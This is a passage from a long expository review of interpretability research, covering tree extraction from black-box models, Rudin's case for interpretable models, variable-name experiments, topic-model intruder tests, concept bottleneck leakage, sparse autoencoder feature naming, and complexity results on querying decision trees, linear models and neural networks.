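Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, describe a method that builds a decision tree to approximate a model and needs only outputs from that model. It first estimates how the inputs are distributed in the training data. The tree starts as a single leaf. For each leaf, the method generates new inputs that would end up there, runs the original model to classify them, and looks for the test that best separates the classes. It then splits the leaf where a test helps most, and repeats this until the tree reaches a chosen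 size. Ordinary tree learning runs short of examples deep in the tree because every test divides them up, but this method can always generate more.

The researchers measured fidelity, or how well the tree's answers match the original model's on new cases. A score of 1 on their classification measure means perfect agreement.

| Task | Patients | Match with a random forest | Match with a neural network | Neural network, ordinary tree learning |
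|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease | 366 | 0.970 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | 0.900 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

These datasets are small, with at most 34 inputs, and the gain over ordinary tree learning is modest. In a simulated task of driving a car up a hill, the tree chose the same action as the original controller 81.3% of the time.

The researchers learned most from a tree extracted from a random forest (a large collection of trees whose predictions are combined by voting) that predicted diabetes from 384 inputs. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the extracted tree rated those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician knew of no medical connection, but suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have urged them to take preventive steps. The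 records fitted this explanation, since patients in the group with no earlier visit had a higher risk than those with one. The researchers warned that relying on the forest could mean withdrawing preventive care from people who needed it. Scoring each input's overall importance would not have revealed the problem, because the pattern appears only within this group.

So a readable structure helped people discover that "low risk" partly meant "has seen a doctor", which is a fault in grounding. But the program-synthesis researcher later acknowledged that the original model was a forest. It also did not predict diabetes itself very well, scoring only 0.24 on the same scale.

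Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to this way of explaining models. If a tree agrees with the original 90% of the time, it explains the other 10% wrongly, and users can't tell which cases those are. Even a tree that always agreed with the original might reach its answers differently. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. But COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race.

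Using the tree instead of the original model avoids this objection. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this for the video game Pong, starting with a neural network that played perfectly. In each round, they let the current tree play, recorded the situations it reached, and used the network to choose the best move in each. They then trained a new tree, giving more weight to situations where a wrong move would do more harm. After 80 rounds, they had a tree with 769 nodes that also played perfectly.

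They then picked five game situations and calculated how far each could change before the tree chose a different move, which took under three seconds per situation. For a neural network playing from the same inputs, a leading verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the situations and ran for an hour on the fifth without finishing.

In a simpler version of Pong, a decision tree with 31 nodes appeared to play perfectly, but an automatic checker found a flaw. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. The original network did not fail in that situation, but they could not tell whether it failed in others.

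The inputs to these trees were a few numbers that somebody had already defined and extracted, such as the ball's position and speed, so the trees did not have to interpret a screen. The trees also grow quickly as tasks get harder. For a simulated running animal, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, and it still scored slightly below the network (4,014 against 4,189). *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that one can always list the rules behind such a tree's action, but denies that deep trees are simulatable in Lipton's sense.

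Someone else in the discussion guessed that a tree imitating GPT-3 would not be very interpretable either, because a person could trace any decision back through the tree but would find it very hard to predict what it would do in a new situation without running it. The program-synthesis researcher answered that being able to trace decisions was already an improvement on neural networks, and that one could make the same complaint about any large software system. That seems right about structural transparency, but an auditor who wants to know how a system will behave next year also needs to be able to predict its behavior.

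### Programs with known building blocks

The program-synthesis researcher's other example was Deep3, a system that reportedly could match the best models of its day at predicting text one character at a time. When asked, the researcher did not know whether such methods had scaled to match current models.

In probabilistic programming, a related field, models are written as programs that include random choices. One researcher in the field agreed with Wentworth that software often produces such programs with uninformative variable names, but thought their structure usually remained clear. People choose the building blocks before the software searches for a program, so whatever it finds consists of pieces they understand. In Saad and colleagues' 2019 work on data collected over time, the pieces describe features such as trends, cycles and sudden changes, and an analyst can inspect the finished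 programs to judge whether a series is likely to be periodic. Language models can already suggest names for code that has lost them, so informative names might be added later, though somebody would still have to check them.

The same researcher argued that a model can be simple enough to interpret and still be useful. The examples were the Unity game engine, which can simulate a physical world, Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread through populations. Each may be too complex for one person to understand in full, but people designed it and learned how to improve it.

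However, people wrote all three by hand, and the researcher admitted that program synthesis is only beginning to reproduce that skill. RenderMan also has an easier job than an image recogniser, because its users tell it what is in the scene. The researcher accepted that readable programs might be worse at recognising low-level visual patterns, but expected them to do well on things like how the parts of furniture fit together.

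Byrnes accepted that a small program for handwritten characters could be both readable and useful, but he worried about a program that models the whole world. It would need to include that tyres are usually black, that Americans have a custom of not wearing white after Labor Day, and a sense of which inequality to try on a certain kind of mathematics problem. Such a program might be a billion times more complicated, and he doubted that its structure would still be clear. He also asked how anyone would put English names on a leading physicist's hunches.

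### Whether readable models cost accuracy

A bank or a court has little reason to choose a readable model that makes worse decisions. Bastani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that choosing a readable model often means sacrificing accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Her claim is about structured data, which she defines as tables of naturally meaningful inputs, such as age or number of past crimes. She argues that if such data is well prepared, deep networks often perform no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

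COMPAS predicts whether people will be arrested again, using more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin reports that a learning algorithm produced an equally accurate model with three if-then rules based only on age and past crimes. A longer form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error. COMPAS is opaque because a company keeps it secret, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about neural networks. But Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones also seem about equally accurate at this task.

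She has seen readability improve accuracy, too. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions about where the data came from, which improved accuracy significantly. The most accurate models were simple ones with few inputs.

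Later tests give her partial support. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It included no black-box model, so it can't show whether readability reduces accuracy, but it found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. One of the strongest methods for predicting quantities was the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work that found this method's accuracy comparable to that of leading black-box models.

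The clearest evidence against Rudin comes from *XNNTab* (2025), which reports that a neural network designed for tables beat the interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and tied with logistic regression on one. The same paper introduced the network, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* warns that such comparisons can unintentionally favour the new method. The paper also presents the network as interpretable. The network uses a sparse autoencoder, which represents its internal activity as patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. If people can reliably read those patterns, the result counts against the claim that simple models are just as accurate, but it also weakens the case for avoiding neural networks.

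Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in recognising images, but thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Her argument is much stronger for courts and banks than for the systems 1a3orn had in mind. Even the hospital records weaken her case, since the linear model did worse than the network despite using engineered inputs.

### Restricting how people build a system

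Some people prefer structured systems because they want proof that a system is safe. One participant in a discussion of Yudkowsky's views compared this to computer security, saying that people make a complex product secure by restricting how they build it, and rarely succeed if they build it any way that works and try to secure it afterwards. Proving that software is secure can be fairly easy if programmers write it in a suitable formal language with good design patterns, but proving even minimal things about an arbitrary program from the internet is very hard. The participant doubted that any method could prove the safety of a model made of 175 billion numbers produced by training.

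The Collatz conjecture shows that even a simple procedure can be hard to prove things about. The procedure takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Starting from 27, the numbers climb as high as 9,232 and take 111 steps to reach 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have not proved it despite a massive effort. A similar problem could easily arise inside a messy system, so the proposed solution is to build systems using methods that never create such problems. For example, a programming language might allow only loops with a fixed maximum number of repetitions, so that a Collatz program limited to 1,000 steps would be certain to stop.

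The proof for the simplified Pong game relied on such a limit. The screen was 20 units high and the ball moved up or down by at least 1 unit per step, so a ball starting in the upper half had to return there within 40 steps unless the paddle missed it. The checker therefore had to examine only 40 steps. If the paddle never misses in those steps, the same reasoning applies again from the new position, so the game goes on forever.

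But the Collatz program is short, readable and about as decomposable as a program can be. Anyone can work through its steps by hand, and still nobody can prove what it will do for every input. So writing a system as a program doesn't prevent this unpredictability without the restriction. Many neural networks are already restricted in this way, because they have a fixed number of layers and finish each calculation in a known number of steps. The number of steps is open-ended again when a chatbot's output becomes part of its next input.

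Byrnes questions what anyone could usefully prove about a very capable AI, since its effects depend on the real world, which no proof system contains. Bastani and colleagues' work on Pong supports him. They could prove that their tree never loses a simplified version of the game because they had all its equations of motion. They had no such equations for the Atari version, so they checked only how stable the tree's choices were. Byrnes similarly argues that it is easy to limit how far ahead a planning program searches, but nobody knows at what depth dangerous plans begin, and a dangerous plan may be shorter than the intended one.

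### How much a smaller system helps

Byrnes, a reviewer, thinks it generally plausible that a probabilistic program needs far fewer parameters than a neural network for the same task. He thinks this matters if it means 5 unlabelled parameters instead of 5,000, but hardly matters if it means a trillion instead of a quadrillion. As a more realistic example, he imagines classifying images with either a network of 100 million weights or 5 million lines of Python containing a million meaningless variable names. He thinks the Python would be less inscrutable, but not by much. *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015) had earlier made a similar argument about linear models. It said deep networks may be harder to understand than linear models when there are few inputs, but not clearly so when there are many correlated ones.

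Another participant questioned whether structured models would be smaller. In their view, a model can have far fewer parameters only if its builders already understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to find. Noise could explain Rudin's results on crime. Whether somebody is arrested again depends on many things that no record contains, so three rules may capture most of the useful information in the records.

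One commenter guessed at the size of the advantage, considering only the largest systems. If people need 1,000 more units of understanding before they can safely trust such systems with critical decisions, converting a large network into a fully labelled Bayes net that is perhaps 10% or 20% less complex might provide between 1 and 5 of those units.

Because the difference is one of degree, Byrnes thinks researchers who built a human-level AI from probabilistic programs would still be in "huge trouble". He concludes that work on making such systems interpretable is urgent whichever approach wins, whereas researchers who favour probabilistic programs tend to treat their advantage in interpretability as a reason to build them.

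## Whether a part means what its name says

Wentworth's argument about labels can be tested. If a part's name doesn't guarantee what the part means, names should sometimes mislead readers. And if grounding is equally hard in every kind of system, a part of a program or a probabilistic model should be no easier to ground than a part of a neural network. Researchers have rarely tested Wentworth's claim directly, but several lines of work on programs, text models and networks bear on it.

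### Programs with their variable names removed

Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers at an Israeli technology company to work out what six short Java routines did. The routines came from popular open-source libraries, and their own names were hidden. For each routine, some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while the others first saw single letters in place of the variable names. After giving an answer, this second group saw the names of either the parameters (the values passed into the routine) or the local variables (which exist only inside it), and finally all the names. Avidan and Feitelson timed how long each developer took to reach a correct answer.

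| What the routine does | Names from the start | Letters first, names later |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses part of a list | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| Finds the first match for any of several phrases | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| Extracts the text between two markers | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| Repeats a text | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
| Swaps several characters at once | 4.5–10 minutes, two of four wrong | 8–12 minutes, all correct |
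| Shortens a text by cutting out its middle | One gave up, one wrong | About as long, all correct |

Good names helped with the first three routines, where the differences were statistically significant despite the small sample. Nobody who began with letters in place of names understood either of the first two routines until the parameter names appeared. These routines are under 30 lines long and every step is visible, yet the developers could not work out what the code was for from its structure alone, at least within the ten minutes they had for each stage.

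The character-swapping routine shows how names can mislead. It takes a text and two strings, searchChars and replaceChars, and replaces each character of the text that appears in searchChars with the character at the same position in replaceChars. Given "hello", "eo" and "oe", it returns "holle". Three of the four developers who saw the names from the start said within minutes that it was an ordinary find-and-replace, which would find no "eo" in "hello" and change nothing. One of them read further and corrected himself, but the other two never did. In the routine that cuts out the middle of a text, a variable called targetSting (misspelled in the original) holds a number, although its name suggests text.

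Avidan and Feitelson conclude that bad names can mislead as much as good ones inform. Their design doesn't quite show whether a wrong name is worse than no name, because the developers who started with letters instead of names saw the real names before they finished. With the character-swapping routine, they needed the names to get the answer. Reading the code before the names could suggest an interpretation seems to have protected them from being misled. This is still useful evidence for Wentworth's worry that calling a node "sprinkler" makes people think they already understand it.

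In larger experiments, good names have usually helped modestly. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, report that 72 professional C# developers found defects about a fifth faster when names were whole words than when they were letters or abbreviations. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports a gain of about 14% among 88 Java developers looking for errors of meaning, but none when they looked for syntax errors, which people can find without understanding the program. The experiments in *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017) detected no significant difference in how well people could modify code. This may be partly because single letters carry meaning too. For example, programmers habitually use "i" as a loop counter.

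Someone reading a program can check a name against the code that uses it, an advantage that none of these averages capture. The developer who corrected himself did so by reading the lines that used the misleading variable, which were on the same page as its name.

### Topics that nobody chose

A topic model is a probabilistic model that describes each document as a mixture of topics. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, so the chance of seeing word w in document d is

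p(w|d) = Σₖ p(w|topic k) · p(topic k|d)

A topic model's structure is as easy to follow as that of a small Bayes net. But an algorithm finds the topics by fitting the model to a collection of texts, and nobody chooses their subjects beforehand. People name the topics afterwards by looking at their most probable words. If those words are "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting", the topic seems to be about art.

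Researchers had long assumed that topics were meaningful. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested this by asking people to spot an intruder among six shuffled words. Five were the topic's most probable words, and the intruder was a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another. If a topic has a theme that people recognise, they should find the intruder easily. Most people immediately pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess with "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

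The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid workers judged each list. On average they found the intruder roughly 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 17% for guessing. Some topics failed badly. One grouped "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican" with "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

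Models that predicted unseen text better tended to have topics that people found harder to interpret. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, usually predicted best and did worst with the human judges. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave the words of unseen articles about 4% more probability on average than the standard model did. Chang and colleagues suggest that the test may have been unfair to it, because an intruder drawn from a closely related topic is harder to spot. But it also did worst on a different test, in which workers read the beginning of an article and picked which of four topics didn't belong to it.

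This supports Wentworth's claim about learned probabilistic models. Fitting a model with a clear structure to data does not ensure that its parts match human concepts, and improving the fit may make the match worse. The intruder test shows that a topic's top words share a theme, but it doesn't check grounding. A topic that looks like "art" might still be active in articles about property auctions. The test with whole articles comes closer to checking grounding, and its results varied by article. People agreed with the models about "Lindy Hop", an article on a dance, but not about "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

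### Networks trained to have named parts

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, are neural networks with parts trained to a specification, like the lane predictor in the self-driving car. One half of the network predicts a list of concepts that experts chose, and the other half makes the final prediction from those concepts alone. For example, a network that grades arthritis in a knee x-ray might first estimate ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and calculate the grade from them. A doctor could see which signs affected the grade and correct any wrong estimates.

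There are three ways to train such a network. In independent training, the first half learns to predict the concepts and the second half learns to predict the grade from the true concepts, as recorded by experts. Sequential training also teaches the first half on its own, but the second half then learns from the first half's estimates. Joint training adjusts both halves at once to reduce a combined error:

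total error = error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues favoured joint training.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, tested whether the information passes through the concepts. Using 36,369 knee x-rays, they trained networks that had only one of the ten signs in the middle, and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that sign. A network that uses the sign as intended should have an error no lower than this predictor's.

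| How the grade was predicted | Error with one sign (range over the ten) | Error with all ten signs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True signs | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained network did almost as well with one sign as with ten, and far better than the true value of any single sign allows. It must have been using the number labelled with that sign to pass on other information about the grade, a problem researchers call leakage. The number can carry this extra information because it can vary continuously, while the sign itself has only a few possible values.

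Leakage can occur even if the first half of the network learns the concepts before anyone gives it a task, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to recognize two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", in pictures of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". They then trained a second network to say whether each digit was odd or even, using only the first network's estimates for the two concepts. It scored 69% instead of the expected 50%.

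The estimates are probabilities, which show how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the estimate helps identify the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with meaningless concepts that they had defined at random.

They also tried adding a spare, unnamed part to hold whatever the named concepts missed. In an artificial task, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and the network had named parts for only two of them. If those two have the same sign, they determine the answer; otherwise the third quantity does. The two signs differ in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so for a random pair of one "yes" and one "no", there is a one-in-four chance that the two concepts can't tell them apart and the pair can only be ranked by guessing. The best possible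 score for ranking such pairs using the two concepts alone is therefore 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875. The jointly trained network scored 0.999, because its two named parts also carried information about the third quantity. The spare part did not fix this. It often failed to pick up the missing quantity, and sometimes picked up the named ones instead.

So a doctor who sees that a network relies heavily on "increased tremors" to diagnose Parkinson's disease can't conclude that tremors are what matters. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that correcting a concept by hand may even make the prediction worse, because the correction removes extra information that the second half of the network depends on. It measures leakage as the accuracy a network gains beyond the best possible with the true concepts. By that measure, leakage in the digit experiment was 19 percentage points.

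Later work has fixed some of this. Hard concept bottlenecks round each estimate to yes or no, which leaves little room for extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding alone may not be enough, because a modest number of yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about simple data. But if the second half also learns only from true concepts, it can't learn what the extra information means, and Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) treat such models as free of leakage by definition. Concept embedding models represent each concept with many numbers to gain accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that this tends to increase leakage. Accurate concepts can leak too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a part that predicts "young" well but also encodes the name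 of a basketball team, which helps the network predict that the person in the picture is male.

Stopping leakage does not guarantee that a concept depends on the right part of the input either. Margeloiu and colleagues used standard methods for highlighting the pixels that affect an estimate, and found that "wing pattern" in a bird-recognition network depended on the whole bird, even with independent training. This may be because every photograph of a species carried the same concept labels, so a network that recognised the species from its overall shape could give the correct wing pattern without looking at the wing. The researchers also suspected that the highlighting methods were poorly suited to these networks. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) later altered irrelevant features of the input and found that many concept models in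 practical use changed their estimates.

### Names for features found after training

Most large networks have no named parts inside, so researchers look for nameable ones afterwards. Single neurons are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many features. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to separate them. It takes the activity of one layer, a list of numbers x, and approximates it as a sum of fixed patterns:

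x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each pattern d is a candidate feature, z is how strongly it is present, and b is a constant. Training reduces the error of this approximation while keeping nearly all the z values at zero. The main experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,304 numbers from a layer of a small Google language model into 73,728 candidate features, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

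Nobody can name that many features by hand, so a language model does it. Typically, it reads about 15 passages that activate a feature strongly and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A model given only this description then predicts which of 100 passages activate the feature, half of which do. A score of 1 means the description predicts the feature's activity perfectly, and 0.5 is chance.

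Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this kind of test on networks that had learned nothing. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activity. In the largest model, feature names scored about as well in the random versions as in the trained one, but in the smallest models the random versions did noticeably worse.

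Features in a random network can receive accurate names because the network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern, and a feature can respond to a single word. When the researchers removed that consistency by giving every occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, the scores fell close to chance. They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract meanings, while in random networks they responded to only one word or a few. A high score therefore shows that a name fits a feature's activity, but not that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

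The list of features to name also varies between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched the features of the two runs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the patterns were very similar. For a network with 160 million weights, 42% of features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, 30% were. Across nine runs on the smaller network, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the others.

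Many of the features that appeared in only one training run had good names. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but its nearest counterpart in another run responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a network's activity rather than the list of features that the network "truly" uses. They also found that runs differed less with an older type of autoencoder and more when the number of features increased.

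The disagreement looks less serious in light of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the next word. The unstable features matter little individually, and different runs seem to describe the same underlying structure in different ways. Two surveyors could agree on every position on a map even if one measured distances north and east and the other measured them north-east and north-west. But the axes would reflect each surveyor's choice as well as the land, and a feature's name may likewise partly reflect the run that produced it. Neural networks are not alone in this. The hospital model with 1,040 inputs had a related problem, because many different sets of weights gave identical predictions.

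Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers made by combining about 20 of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four leading types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a closely related type recovered 3 of the 3,200. Paulo and Belrose had found TopK less consistent between runs than the older type of autoencoder, so consistency may be a poor guide to correctness, though the artificial test didn't include the older type.

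On a real language model, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose patterns had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted version scored 0.87 for the quality of its names, against 0.90 for the ordinary one. A harder test checks whether changing features can alter one fact and leave others alone. For example, an edit might make a model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. On this test, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

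However, the "close to random" rule still left room for training to change the patterns. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting pattern, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any pattern at right angles to it that training might favour. When the researchers fixed the patterns completely, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6 and the approximation of the network's activity became much worse. So training contributes something that these tests can detect. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

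### Whether choosing the parts makes grounding easier

In every one of these systems, people have given parts plausible names that turned out to be wrong. To that extent, Wentworth is right that a readable format doesn't guarantee that its labels are accurate. His stronger claim, that interpretation is equally hard in every system, fits the evidence less well, because a wrong name is much easier to discover when somebody decided in advance what the part should represent.

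Margeloiu and colleagues could test the knee network against the true signs that experts had recorded for each x-ray. No such record exists for a sparse autoencoder feature. Its name summarizes its activity, so checking the name against more of that activity can show that the summary is inaccurate but can't show that the feature is the wrong unit to name. Researchers also can't tell how many features they have missed, except in data they made up themselves. Topics have a similar problem, although anyone can read a topic's complete definition, which is a list of words. In a program, the reader can see how the code computes and uses each variable.

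Choosing what each part represents helps only if training doesn't then change it. Under joint training, a part labelled as a clinical sign came to carry any information that improved the grade, but it kept the expert's label. Training the two halves independently prevents this, and is almost as accurate when the experts' list covers the task. With all ten signs, independent training had an error of 0.44, against 0.42 for joint training. With a single sign, the error could be as high as 0.79. The bird data came with 112 concepts for 200 species. Nobody has a comparable list for everything a language model needs to represent, so designers can't yet do this for the systems whose parts people most want to understand.

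## Proofs about which models are easier to query

People can learn useful things about a system without knowing what its internal parts stand for. If a bank refuses a purchase, the customer may want to know what would have changed the decision, or which facts were enough to cause it. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used questions like these to define "more interpretable" mathematically. For a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering the question takes less computation. They claim only that this definition lets them compare common beliefs about interpretability with what they can prove, not that it is the right one.

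### Three questions about a majority vote

In these proofs, every input is 0 or 1 and every model outputs yes or no. For example, a model might pass a proposal if at least two of three voters support it. Given the votes (1,1,0), it outputs yes.

One can ask for the fewest changes that would alter the output. Here one change is enough, because if the first voter switches sides, only one supporter is left.

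Another query is to find the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output, whatever the other inputs are. Here that set has two inputs, because the third vote makes no difference once the first two voters are in favour, while a single vote in favour is not enough if the other two voters are against.

The last question is about a partial input, in which the first vote is 1 and the other two are open. The open votes can be 11, 10, 01 or 00, and the proposal passes in three of these four cases. If the open votes were coin tosses, the proposal would have a 75% chance of passing.

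With three voters, anyone can answer all this by listing the eight possible inputs. With many more inputs, listing them takes too long, and whether there is a shortcut depends on the kind of model.

A linear model of the vote adds up the inputs and outputs yes if the total is at least 2. To find the fewest input changes that reverse the output, a computer ranks the inputs by how strongly each supports the current output and flips the strongest first. For a decision tree, the computer gives every leaf with the opposite answer a count of 0, then works back to the root, adding 1 for each branch that requires a changed input. Both methods are fast even for large models.

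Finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output is harder in a tree. Suppose the votes are (1,0,1) and the tree tests the voters in order. It has to test all three, so its path lists three votes, although the first and third are enough to fix the output. The path that makes a tree look transparent always gives a reason for the decision, but not necessarily the shortest one.

### What the questions cost

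Barceló and colleagues compared decision diagrams, linear models and multilayer networks. Their decision diagrams include ordinary decision trees but also allow branches to rejoin. No path tests the same input twice. The networks use ReLU units, a common type that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

They sorted the questions into standard complexity classes:

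- **Polynomial time** means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square.
- **NP-complete** means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but every known way of finding one can take exponentially long.
- **coNP-complete** problems are the mirror image. A computer can check a counterexample quickly, but showing that none exists can take exponentially long.
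- **Σ₂ᵖ-complete** problems are harder still, because even checking a proposed answer is a coNP problem.
- **#P-complete** problems ask how many solutions there are, and researchers believe they are harder than all the others.

Nobody has proved that these classes really differ. The comparisons assume that they do, as nearly all researchers in the field believe.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
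|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that alter the output | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that fixes the output | NP-complete, even for trees | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given set fixes the output | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions with output yes | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams do better than networks on every question. Linear models do better than networks on all but the last, so the belief that Lipton disputed has a good deal of truth under this definition. Overall, neither diagrams nor linear models do better than the other.

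The last question, counting completions, is hard for both linear models and networks, but it is harder for networks. For a linear model, exact counting is hard only when the weights have many digits, and even then a fast method can approximate the count as closely as desired. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, counting for networks is hard even when the weights have few digits, and no fast method can approximate the count to any desired accuracy.

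Networks are hard to query because they can reproduce any logic circuit. A ReLU unit that computes 1 − x turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and one that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. A network can therefore encode a hard problem. Suppose a museum wants a guard at one or both ends of every corridor. A network could have one input for each junction, showing whether a guard stands there, and output yes if every corridor is covered. Starting from no guards, where the output is no, the fewest input changes that produce a yes is the smallest number of guards the museum needs. Deciding whether a given number of guards is enough is a well-known NP-complete problem, so a method that quickly found the fewest changes for every network would solve it and every other NP-complete problem quickly.

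A few layers are enough for this construction, so the table doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. To compare them, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, a finer theory that treats one part of the problem as small, in this case the number of changes. Some NP-complete problems can be solved quickly when that part is small. Deciding whether k guards are enough takes time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the floor plan, so the problem can be solved quickly for ten guards even in an enormous museum. Other problems seem to have no such method, and researchers arrange them in a hierarchy of difficulty.

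The fewest-changes question is strictly easier to answer for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. The same holds for networks with 3t + 3 layers compared with 9t + 27, for any positive whole number t. This result assumes that the levels of the hierarchy differ, and it covers only networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of neurons. It supports the idea that depth makes networks harder to query, but it doesn't show that a 12-layer network is harder than a 6-layer one.

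### Combining simple models

The majority vote can also be written as an ensemble of three trees with one test each. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how voting affects how hard explanations are to compute. They added a question about Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. A computer can answer four of the five questions in polynomial time for a single tree, but all five are hard for an ensemble of trees.

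The questions stay hard even if no tree in the ensemble exceeds a fixed size, so the difficulty comes from the voting. Combining neural networks doesn't make them harder to query, but only because the networks and the vote between them amount to one larger network, and a single network is already hard to query.

Limiting the number of trees does help. For a fixed number of trees, four of the five questions take polynomial time. The exception is finding the smallest set that fixes the output, which is hard even for one tree. Any input ends up in one leaf of each tree, so k trees with m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations of leaves for a computer to go through. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations, but 100 trees with three leaves each, which also have 300 leaves in total, can have up to 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep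 trees over many shallow ones. That makes the questions easier to answer by computer, though a person might well find the shallow trees easier to read one at a time.

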